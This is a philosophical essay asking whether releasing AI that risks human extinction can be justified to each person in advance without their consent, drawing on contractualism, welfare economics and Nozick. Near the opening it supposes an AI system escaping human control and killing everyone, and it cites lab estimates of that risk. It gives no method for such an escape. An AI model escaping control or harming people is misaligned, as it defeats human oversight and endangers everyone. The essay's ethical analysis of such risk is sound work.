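# Justifying catastrophic AI risk to each person in advance, and whether that can replace consent

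## What it means to justify a risk to each person

Ex ante contractualism is the view in moral philosophy that a risky policy is permissible if those who choose it can justify it to each person it affects. The justification must be based on that person's own prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Philosophers have mostly applied this view to vaccines, road traffic and speeding ambulances. Advanced AI is a harder case because it may endanger everyone alive.

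Suppose a company is about to release a new AI system. The system may bring large benefits, but it may also escape human control and kill everyone, and nobody knows how to measure that risk well. The company has sought consent from almost none of the people who would die. Is it permissible to release the system?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares this decision with a taxi driver's. The driver reaches a canal as the bridge begins to lift and asks the family in his car whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family should decline. Häggström thinks the developer has even more reason for restraint, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, because eight billion lives are at stake, and because the developer, unlike the driver,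 does not ask the people it puts at risk.

That risk is easy to refuse, though, because the benefit is only five minutes. If a passenger were dying and the hospital were across the canal, a 1% risk might be well worth running. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) similarly compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence with the right aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing. However, a surgical patient decides whether to have the operation.

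Developers themselves describe the danger as real. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also acknowledged that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop matching safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A month earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for solving this problem for superintelligence (Axios, 2026,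 *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

Such figures are personal judgements. Critics suspect they are marketing, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. But even if Hubinger's figure were ten times too high, the risk would still match the taxi driver's. That seems reason enough to ask the ethical question about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers all or a large part of humanity.

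### Agreement, imagined agreement and justification

Actual consent is permission that a person has given knowingly and freely, and could have refused. AI developers do not have this from the people they put at risk, so they cannot defend going ahead by saying that people agreed. Häggström reckons that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked very few people, or perhaps none, for permission to risk their lives. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* is a polemic built on the same grievance. Customers do not consent to the risk by signing up for a company's product. Someone who never uses a chatbot runs the same risk as a paying subscriber, so turning down the product does not let anyone refuse the risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

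The developer might instead appeal to hypothetical consent, the claim that a person would agree, or would have reason to agree, if asked under suitable conditions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* (1998) counts the split between actual and hypothetical consent among the most fundamental divisions in the subject. Few people object when a surgeon relies on hypothetical consent to operate on an unconscious accident victim. But a car's owner may well object if a neighbour takes it without asking, on the ground that the owner would surely have said yes. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, finds hypothetical consent puzzling because it seems to matter morally in many cases, yet there seem to be reasons of principle why it could not. He argues that in some cases those reasons fail.

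The surgeon has no way to ask permission, but the neighbour does, and AI developers are mostly in the neighbour's position. If asked, people would probably say no. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A developer can still use the other half of the definition and claim that people would have *reason* to agree if they understood what they stood to gain, but that argument no longer depends on the answer they would actually give.

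A developer could also defend the policy without appealing to agreement, by claiming to be able to justify it to each person, including those who have refused or would refuse. An example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, illustrates how this could work. City officials need to remove hazardous waste from a site near people's homes. Digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of anyone directly exposed, but leaving it in place is much more dangerous, and evacuating the city is not feasible. The officials put up barriers, warn everybody to stay indoors, and dig. They do not ask for residents' consent, and a resident's objection does not stop the work. Most people would say the officials act permissibly, because they can give every resident a good reason for what they do.

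In the officials' case, residents can protect themselves by staying inside. Scanlon thinks it is important that people have such a choice, because they have reason to want some control over their exposure to risk. Nobody has a similar way to avoid an AI catastrophe, so any justification the developer offers each person must come almost entirely from what that person stands to gain.

### Contractualism and the strongest complaint

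This defence is based on contractualism, the theory that Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. The word is sometimes used more broadly for any view that bases morality on agreement. On Scanlon's account, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". Whether a policy is acceptable therefore depends on whether anyone has good enough grounds to protest, not on whether anyone actually protests.

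To have grounds for rejecting a principle, a person needs an objection to it on her own behalf, and she must compare that objection with what the alternatives would do to others. Suppose a principle costs her a week's wages, and every alternative would cost somebody else a year's wages. She has an objection, but she cannot reasonably reject the principle, because the other person would fare much worse under any alternative. In Scanlon's theory, people know their own circumstances and want to be able to justify themselves to others. John Rawls, the other well-known contract theorist of the period, instead had people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own identity and circumstances.

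A complaint is one person's objection to a policy. Its strength is how much that person stands to lose under the policy compared with an alternative. For each available policy, a contractualist finds the strongest complaint any one person has against it, then chooses the policy whose strongest complaint is weakest. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, without adding different people's complaints together.

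Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving one person, Ann, from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would prevent the headaches instead of saving Ann if there were enough of them, perhaps billions. A contractualist compares Ann's complaint with each headache sufferer's complaint separately. Ann has more to lose in every comparison, so the contractualist saves her no matter how many headaches there are. Rüger notes that many people think this is obviously the correct answer.

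The ban on adding complaints together seems to give the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and the lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each of the six would die if not rescued, so no complaint is stronger than any other, and the lifeguard might as well toss a coin. Most people think she should save the five. Some contractualists reply that the sixth swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, which leaves the claims of the other four to decide the matter. Derek Parfit's cases are harder to answer in this way. In one of them, Blue and up to a million others will all die at 30 unless they are helped. One option lets Blue live to 70 and does nothing for the rest, while the other lets everyone live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option and no one else would lose more than five under the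 first, so one-by-one comparison favours Blue. Parfit thought that clearly false, and it is hard to disagree with him. Contractualists can accept that Blue should be favoured, or they can loosen the ban and risk moving back towards utilitarianism.

Under the ban, a developer defending AI development must show that the benefits are large for each person individually. A product that is useful to hundreds of millions of customers gives each of them only a modest benefit, and no number of modest benefits can outweigh one person's complaint against being killed. This is why defenders of AI development so often turn to disease and ageing, and argue that a person who bears the risk also stands to gain many years of life.

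People can have complaints that aren't only about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rule that assigns burdens by race. Assigning the same burdens at random would leave just as many people equally badly off, but those who lose under the racial rule can object that it treats them with disrespect. People put in mortal danger without being asked might have a complaint of this kind. If so, comparing life expectancies would miss part of their complaint.

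### Before and after the draw

So far the losses have been certain. With a risk, the strength of a complaint depends on when one measures it. In one example of a lottery, a thousand people in a town have a chronic illness. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, each of them is at 9. The town's doctors have a thousand doses of a medicine. Of these, 999 will cure whoever takes them and one will kill, but nobody can tell which. The doctors can either hand out all the doses at random or hand out none.

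Judging the policy *ex ante* means judging it by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Without the medicine, each patient is certain to get 9 points. With it, each has a 999 in 1,000 chance of 10 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 0, for an expected value of 9.99. A patient's complaint against treatment is the 9 points she could lose multiplied by the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them, or 0.009. Her complaint against no treatment is the 1 point she could gain multiplied by the 999 in 1,000 chance of gaining it, or 0.999. The second complaint is more than a hundred times stronger, so the doctors should give out the medicine.

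Judging the policy *ex post* means considering the benefits and harms that people end up with, including harms to victims who cannot yet be identified. The doctors know that somebody will get the lethal dose and lose 9 points, even though they don't know who. Nobody who goes without treatment loses more than 1 point. On this view, the patient who dies has the strongest complaint, so the doctors should withhold the medicine.

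Judging ex post and judging ex ante both create problems for contractualists. If they judge ex post, they seem to have to forbid ordinary driving, since blameless drivers in any large city will eventually kill someone, and that death is worse than the inconvenience to anyone else of not driving. If they judge ex ante, they can tell the patient who drew the lethal dose only that treatment was the better bet for her when the doctors chose. Ex ante contractualism, which Johann Frick developed, accepts this answer. Its defenders discount each person's complaint against a risk by how unlikely the harm is for that person, then choose the policy whose strongest complaint is weaker than that of any alternative. The ex ante Pareto principle also supports their choice in the lottery. Under that principle, an option should be chosen if it gives every person higher expected well-being than every other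 option. Rüger admits to finding Frick's main argument very seductive but rejects it.

In a variant of this case, the medicine works only if the doctors put it in the town's water, so either everyone gets a random dose or no one does. One resident refuses because she has lived with the illness for years and does not want to gamble. Her ex ante complaint is still 0.009, the same as her neighbours', and the doctors can still show her that treatment improves her prospects. A developer about to release a dangerous AI system is in a similar position towards people who refuse the risk, except that a single random outcome may decide what happens to everyone. The question is whether justification in advance makes actual consent unnecessary, or whether her refusal matters in a way the calculation leaves out.

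Someone also has to weigh the risks and benefits for each person. In the medical example, the doctors know the odds, and the harm of the illness to each patient is given. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, and people differ over how much they would value a longer life and how much danger they would accept for it. If developers make these estimates themselves, they are judging their own case. An alternative is a deliberating panel of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and reach a judgement. Even if the test can replace consent, someone needs the standing to apply it, and whether such a panel can do so on behalf of everyone else is a separate question.

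## Agreement in expectation in welfare economics, 1955 to 2017

The doctors in the town could tell every patient that treatment would improve her prospects. Economists studied such choices long before contractualists did, and named the rule behind the doctors' choice after Vilfredo Pareto.

To state the ex ante Pareto principle exactly, list the scenarios that might turn out to be real, such as "dose number 412 is the lethal one". Let p(s) be the probability of scenario s, and let wᵢ(x, s) be the well-being of person i in that scenario if the doctors choose option x. Her expected well-being under x is

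Eᵢ(x) = Σₛ p(s) × wᵢ(x, s).

If every person's expected well-being is higher under x than under y, then x is better than y. On a stronger version, x is better if somebody's expected well-being is higher under x and nobody's is lower. Under Pareto indifference, x and y are equally good if each person's expected well-being is the same under both.

The principle is hard to object to. If a decision affected only one person, someone acting purely for her sake would choose the option that gave her better prospects. The principle applies the same reasoning to groups in which one option gives every member better prospects, so nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Contractualists have a further reason to accept it. If each person's discounted complaint against option y is stronger than her complaint against option x, then the strongest complaint against y must be stronger than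 the strongest against x. Frick later appealed to the principle in defending ex ante contractualism.

The formula does not specify whose probabilities to use, or how to identify person i when the decision maker knows people only by a name or a description, and both omissions later caused problems.

### From unanimity to utilitarianism

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved that a seemingly modest Pareto rule comes close to implying utilitarianism. He started from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One of these conditions, independence,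 requires that swapping one prize in a lottery for another she likes equally well not change how much she likes the lottery.

Harsanyi assumed that every individual's preferences meet these conditions, and that the preferences of an impartial observer, who ranks options on behalf of society, meet them too. He also assumed Pareto indifference, so that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives, that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

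u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

If the observer also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive. If she measures everyone's utility on a common scale and treats everyone alike, the weights are equal, and the best option is the one with the greatest total utility.

The two-person case shows why the theorem holds. By Pareto indifference, the social value of a prospect depends only on each person's expected utility. Let V(r, t) be the value of a prospect that gives the first person expected utility r and the second t, with V(0, 0) = 0. A fair coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each person an expected utility of 1, so it is worth V(1, 1). The observer values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, so the toss is also worth half of V(2, 0) plus half of V(0, 2). By the same reasoning, a toss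 between (2, 0) and (0, 0) shows that V(1, 0) is half of V(2, 0), and likewise V(0, 1) is half of V(0, 2). Therefore V(1, 1) = V(1, 0) + V(0, 1). The value of benefiting both people is the sum of the values of benefiting each alone, so how the benefits are spread has no importance of its own.

Whether this amounts to utilitarianism depends on what the utilities measure. The philosopher John Broome has called this doubt "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's argument, according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The utilities only represent how people rank gambles. If everyone is cautious, each person's utility might be the square root of her well-being. Adding up square roots favours the badly off, because an extra unit of well-being counts for more when a person has little, and a utilitarian would reject that. Amartya Sen criticised the theorem in the 1970s and 1980s as having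 little bearing on ethics. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend its relevance by starting from a utilitarian ranking of options that involve no risk. They argue that if this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem's formula for evaluating societies is a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

The objection has less force against the ex ante Pareto principle as stated above, because that principle already measures each person's prospects in expected well-being. Anyone who accepts that measure, Pareto indifference and Harsanyi's assumption about the observer has to add up well-being across people, and so has to let Ann die to prevent enough headaches. A contractualist who wants to save Ann and keep the principle therefore has to deny that a good social ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

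### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond gave a reason for denying it in 1967. In a version of his case, Alice and Belinda both need something that only one of them can have. It is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the other gets 0. The options are to give it to Alice or to toss a fair coin for it.

An impartial observer has no reason to prefer that Alice rather than Belinda get the good, so she regards (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good. Independence allows her to replace (0, 1) with (1, 0) in the coin toss without changing the toss's value. Alice then gets the good however the coin lands, so Harsanyi's observer must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the good to Alice outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Belinda a fair chance. That seems right, but the utilitarian total gives no reason to prefer the toss, since it is 1 either way.

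Diamond objects to the observer's independence condition, not to the ex ante Pareto principle. Compared with favouring Alice, tossing the coin lowers her expected well-being from 1 to 0.5 and raises Belinda's from 0 to 0.5, so their interests conflict and the principle does not apply. Ex ante contractualists can agree with him. If the options are to favour Alice, favour Belinda or toss a coin, they should toss the coin, because whoever loses out under direct favouritism has a complaint of 1, while neither woman's complaint against the coin exceeds 0.5.

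A defender of Harsanyi can answer that "Belinda loses a fair toss" and "Belinda never had a chance" are different outcomes, and that the second is worse. Preferring the coin is then consistent with independence. But the value of an outcome no longer depends only on how well off people are, so Harsanyi's argument no longer establishes ordinary utilitarianism.

The principle does apply to a slightly different version of the example. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, compares the coin toss with an option that gives each woman slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49, for certain. Both women expect more from the toss, so under the principle the decision maker should toss the coin. An egalitarian would rather give them 0.49 each, because the toss is sure to leave one of them with nothing. People who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances therefore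 have a reason to doubt the principle even when everybody agrees on the odds.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In Harsanyi's framework, everyone faces the same lotteries and agrees on the odds, so people differ only in what they want, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. In real disputes, people often all want peace and prosperity but expect different policies to bring them about. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice allows for this by giving each person her own probabilities as well as her own utilities. The Pareto principle becomes much less plausible when it is applied to expected utilities based on each person's own probabilities.

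Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, coined the phrase "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people agree on an option for conflicting reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2015, gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life disappears. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra traffic, which would make life more convenient and leave the traditions they love intact. Mongin argues that an international organisation willing to pay for the bridge should give this unanimity no weight.

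The problem is easier to see with numbers. Suppose two rival states could race to build a powerful AI system. Whichever state controls the system gains 10, and the other loses 15. If they do not race, both stay at 0. Each state puts its own chance of winning at 80%, so each expects

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5.

Each state expects to do better by racing, so a Pareto principle that uses each side's own beliefs would favour the race. But their estimated chances of winning add up to 160%, so the estimates cannot both be right. Let p be the probability that the first state wins. The first state expects to gain only if 10p − 15(1 − p) is positive, which requires p to be above 0.6. The second expects to gain only if p is below 0.4. No value of p satisfies both conditions, and adding a chance that both lose control of the system, to the harm of both, would not change that. Without that added chance,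 their expected gains add up to −5 whatever p is, because the loser loses 15 and the winner gains only 10. At even odds, each state should expect to lose 2.5.

Gilboa and his co-authors use a duel to make the same point. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If each puts his own chance at 85% or more, they both prefer to fight. Either could back down, so each also has the other's actual consent. Gilboa and his co-authors claim only that society cannot justify the duel by pointing to this agreement, not that someone should stop it.

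Mongin defends this conclusion by asking what reasons an observer could have for following a unanimous preference. He thinks a preference is not a reason by itself, so the observer has to look at the reasons people have for their preferences. If those reasons conflict, she cannot adopt all of them, and unanimity gives her no way to choose between them. She may still support the bridge, but only because she has accepted one group's reasons over the other's.

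Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows that if two people in Savage's framework have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many gambles that both would accept for opposite reasons. Such cases also underlie an impossibility theorem. If the individuals and the observer all meet Savage's conditions, the individuals' beliefs and values differ enough, and the observer must follow every unanimous strict preference, then she has to copy one individual's probabilities or one individual's utilities. If she must respect the stronger version of the principle, she can have no consistent ranking.

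Mongin also claims that unanimity can be spurious without any uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, sentimentalists the reverse, and each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. He would give their agreement no weight either. This is less convincing, because the cynics and the sentimentalists will all get a result they prefer, whereas at least one of the duellists is making a mistake that may kill him. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) similarly argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that people can sensibly trade because their tastes differ, since tastes cannot be wrong, but that a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody is mistaken.

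Ex ante contractualists can partly avoid the problem because they compare people's expected well-being rather than their preferences. Mongin distinguishes the two. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for her. But expected well-being depends on probabilities, and a contractualist who lets each person use her own would have to accept that racing is justifiable to both states.

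### Using shared probabilities

The obvious fix, which removes the impossibility, is to respect unanimity only when people agree about the odds. Gilboa and colleagues define a lottery as an option for which everyone assigns the same probability to each set of outcomes, and they apply Pareto indifference only to lotteries. Under their assumptions, a social ranking satisfies this restricted principle exactly when society's utilities are a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. If the observer gives the two rival states equal weight, she averages 80% and 20% to get a 50% chance that the first state wins, and finds that both should expect a loss.

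The condition in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* is less restrictive. People may disagree about the odds, but there must be a set of beliefs they could all share that would justify everyone's preference. The race fails this test because no value of p works for both states, and the duel fails for the same reason.

People who value the possible outcomes in the same way can disagree about probabilities and still agree on what to choose. Suppose an option is worth choosing if its chance of success is above 50%, and one person puts the chance at 60% and another at 90%. Any average of their estimates is also above 50%, so the option is still worth choosing. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a similar principle that Danan and colleagues introduced in 2016, which requires society to follow a unanimous preference when people have the same tastes over the relevant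 outcomes. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but people differ over how much a longer life or national power is worth, so a dispute about AI will often involve disagreement about values as well as probabilities.

Even agreement about the odds can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, see only their own ball and put it back. An observer privately asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person has also drawn one. If both answer 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even and the probability they agreed on is badly wrong. She avoids the error only because she can combine what each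 of them knows.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls the same difficulty "complementary ignorance" and notes that the restricted principle of Gilboa and his co-authors forces society to accept the mistaken agreement. In Mongin's example, the problem disappears if the two people tell each other their answers, because each can then infer what the other drew and correct the estimate.

Economists of the "ex post school", such as Peter Hammond, instead let the observer respect people's rankings of final outcomes but use her own probabilities rather than theirs. This rules out the race, but Mongin complains that these economists do not explain how the observer should arrive at her probabilities. That is a large omission in the case of AI, because experts disagree so widely about it.

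### Expected benefits under different names

The remaining gap in the formula concerns person i. In *The ex ante pareto principle*, Mahtani (2017) argued that a person's prospects can depend on how the decision maker refers to that person, even when the probabilities are settled. Her argument relies on a puzzle from the logician Gottlob Frege. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but an ancient Greek who did not know this could be sure that Hesperus was overhead and doubt that Phosphorus was.

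*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020) describes a medical case. A doctor is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine that both need. A whole dose gives a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. The receptionist tells the doctor that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is on her way. The doctor knows that these are her two patients, but she doesn't know whether Alice is Ms Smith or Ms Jones and thinks both equally likely. She can give the whole dose to the first arrival or give each patient half.

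| Expected well-being | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the doctor thinks of her patients as Alice and Belinda, both have better prospects if the first arrival gets the whole dose, so the principle counts against splitting it. If she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, splitting is better for one of them, so the principle does not apply. The patients, the policies and the doctor's evidence are the same in both cases.

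Mahtani argues that the difference does not arise simply from using outcomes instead of prospects in the calculation for Ms Smith and Ms Jones. It remains if the medicine has a small chance of failing, in which case even Ms Smith has only an expected benefit. The problem can also arise without two sets of ordinary names. Whenever the doctor is uncertain about something, such as how a coin has landed under the sofa, she can define "the F" as Alice if it landed heads and Belinda if it landed tails.

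Mahtani mentions that the problem extends to theories that compare people's claims before the outcome, which gives contractualists reason to worry. In the town's medical lottery, we can describe one patient as "whoever will get the lethal dose". Under that description, her expected well-being is 9 without treatment and 0 with it, so her complaint against treatment is 9, as in the ex post calculation, instead of 0.009.

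Mahtani considers a version of the principle on which an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects under *some* complete set of names. This version turns the principle into utilitarianism. Suppose six people expect 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units of well-being. The decision maker can use an unseen roll of a die to define six new names, each equally likely to belong to any of the six people. Every new name then has an expected well-being of 2, a sixth of the total. An option with a bigger total gives all of these names better prospects, so the option with the biggest total is always best. Harsanyi had used a similar idea in another argument for utilitarianism, in which a person judges societies as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them.

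She prefers to require that an option give better prospects under *every* complete set of names. This keeps the principle coherent, but it then applies to far fewer choices. It still applies when everyone fares alike in each scenario, since swapping names then changes nothing, and some philosophers would limit the principle to such equally shared risks. But adding a single bystander can stop it from applying. Suppose Martha can have either a sure 4 or an even chance of 9 or 0, while Neil has 15 whatever happens. The gamble improves Martha's prospects to 4.5 and leaves Neil's unchanged. But the decision maker can define a name that belongs to Neil if Martha would win and to Martha if she would lose. Its bearer expects 7.5 if Martha gambles and 9.5 if she does not, so the principle no longer supports the gamble.

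Bovens thinks it is too strict to require agreement under every set of names. If half a dose of medicine does almost nothing, Alice and Belinda should both want to toss a coin for the whole dose. But the decision maker can also call the patients Ms Lucky and Ms Unlucky, according to who will win the toss. Ms Unlucky is sure to get nothing from the toss and would be slightly better off with half a dose. The requirement therefore stops the principle from supporting a fair lottery in the sort of case where a lottery seems most reasonable.

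The alternative is to fix one way of naming people, as everyone does without noticing in ordinary cases. This would exclude the name "Ms Unlucky". Mahtani objects that choosing the names is itself a moral choice, and the principle was attractive because it seemed to require no such choice. She also doubts that allowing only names that refer to the same person in every scenario would solve the problem. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" are both good names, but for a decision maker who does not know that they belong to one man, there are scenarios in which they belong to two. Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk defend the principle in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025), with a solution similar to a standard one in the logic of knowledge. They add that even if the puzzle had no solution, it would do only limited damage to welfare economics and ethics.

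A contractualist might have her own reason to identify people by names such as "Alice" rather than by descriptions such as "the patient who will get the lethal dose". She wants to justify a policy *to* people, and before the draw nobody knows who fits that description. She can address Alice, whose expected well-being already includes the chance that she is that patient. This is a reasonable answer to Mahtani, but it relies on a moral view about who is owed a justification and when. Someone who thinks the eventual victim's complaint should count in full has no reason to accept it.

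## Why consent was demanded and why a veto for everyone was rejected, 1973 to 2017

The simplest way to justify a risk to Alice is to ask her whether she will take it. If she understands the risk and agrees, nobody has to estimate her expected well-being or decide how to refer to her. Medicine came to work this way during the twentieth century. Patients once trusted their doctors to decide for them, but now even a patient who knows nothing about medicine can overrule her doctors. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, called the voluntary consent of human subjects "absolutely essential", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the same doctrine came to dominate ordinary treatment.

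Some writers tried to extend this power from patients to everyone who lives near a factory or a railway, but critics replied that this would stop nearly every large project. Others hoped that an imagined agreement could replace a real one, but critics objected that an imagined agreement binds nobody. Both objections made it attractive to look for a justification that does not depend on agreement.

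### Risk and compensation

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, started from the view that each person's rights form a boundary around her that others normally need her permission to cross. He then asked why people should not be free to cross it without permission, as long as they pay for the damage.

His main answer is that some acts cause fear even when people expect to be compensated. Someone who learns that a stranger may take her car next month, and will fully make up for the loss and inconvenience, need not spend the month in dread. But she will be afraid if she learns that he may break her arm, even if he promises to pay her $500 more than full compensation. If assault were allowed whenever the victim was compensated, everyone would live with this fear, but only those whose arms were broken would be paid. If assailants had to get permission first, no one would have reason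 for this fear, because anyone could refuse.

Paying afterwards can also shortchange the victim. Suppose crossing Belinda's boundary is worth $100 to a stranger and does her $20 of harm. A payment of $20 leaves her no worse off, but if he had needed her permission, she could have held out for part of the other $80. Nozick thought that where fear is involved, it is almost impossible to know what price the two would have agreed on unless they actually negotiate.

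Nozick argued against forbidding every crossing to which the victim has not agreed in advance, because this would punish people for accidents and make everyone's life less secure. Permission may also be impossible or very expensive to get. The victim may be spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence, or it may be clear that an act will harm somebody but not whom. A sufficiently valuable act might then be permissible if whoever does it compensates the victim afterwards, though Nozick admitted that he had no precise rule for how valuable the act must be.

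Nozick specified that the obstacle to getting consent must be something other than the victim's refusal. An AI developer cannot negotiate with eight billion people, but that does not entitle it to ignore those who have already said no. The developer also could not compensate people afterwards. Nozick worried about injuries that no money can make good and about debts that the person responsible cannot pay. A catastrophe that killed everyone would involve both, and would leave nobody to compensate.

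Most risks are too small to frighten anyone individually, though many together may be frightening, and banning every one would be needlessly strict. Nozick pointed out that a mine or a railway can endanger a passer-by as much as forcing him to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough chambers. A society might still forbid the roulette but allow mines and trains because it finds them valuable enough. That seems right, but then the size of a risk does not by itself determine whether someone may impose it. Somebody must also judge what the activity is worth, and Nozick noted that without a central authority nobody is able or entitled to make that judgement for everyone.

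He also considered a fixed cutoff, under which an act violates a person's rights if the probability of harm multiplied by its severity reaches a certain value. If death has a severity of 1,000,000, the loss of a finger has a severity of 1,000 and the cutoff is 1, then nobody may impose a one-in-a-million chance of death or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a finger. The cutoff permits smaller risks, but it also permits a thief to take a nearly worthless coin, which anyone who believes in property rights will say violates them. It also ignores what the person at risk stands to gain. Häggström's taxi driver imposes the same expected harm whether he jumps the canal to save five minutes or to get a dying passenger to hospital.

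Nozick needed an account of risk because he wanted to defend a minimal state against anarchists. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) sets out his argument using an imagined place with no state, where most people pay one dominant agency to protect them. Others prefer to enforce their rights themselves, which exposes their neighbours to open conflict, or at least the fear of it. On this argument, the agency may therefore forbid private enforcement, but it must compensate the people it restricts. They never agree to this, so compensation has to replace their consent.

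Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's defence of the state fails at every step, and that Nozick implicitly treats rights as restricted rather than absolute. Nozick was answering anarchists who objected that a state initiates force when it shuts down a competing protection service. That objection is hard to answer if rights are absolute, but an absolute right against risk would also forbid running trains, because trains put people at risk.

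### A veto for each person

In 2006 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land use and business, and argued that they fail. A patient can stop an operation by refusing consent. If everyone who lives near a planned railway has the same power, a single resident can stop the railway. If a majority can overrule her, she has to live with noise and danger she did not agree to. Hansson thought it unrealistic to give everyone a veto, but he also thought that anything less was not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström quotes these words when he applies the dilemma to AI.

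Giving everyone a veto can block a project that almost everyone accepts. Suppose a railway affects 10,000 people, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With millions of people, it is effectively zero, even for an excellent project. A veto also favours whatever is already in place. If the railway would replace a dangerous road, the people the road will kill cannot veto keeping it.

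Hansson also objected that planners often cannot say exactly whom a project will affect, so they do not know whose consent to seek. More importantly, asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. This is a problem even if everybody says yes, since people may accept a poor plan only because nobody has shown them a better one. If the public could choose only between releasing an AI system and abandoning it, people could not ask for slower development or a safer design. Hansson allowed that informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

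A clinic and a railway differ in more than the number of people involved. In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) sets scale aside and compares medical and technological practice by their aims and by what is known about the risks, among other things.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius replied to Hansson's kind of objection in 2009. He argued that some collective decisions can reasonably give people a veto, and that in others each person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. Suppose a woman owns land that means nothing to her, and other people can survive only by using it. It is hard to believe that her ownership entitles her to refuse. Varelius thought that self-ownership could not justify a general veto either, because if it did, nobody could have a moral duty she did not want. He also favoured compensating people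 whose interests a decision overrides.

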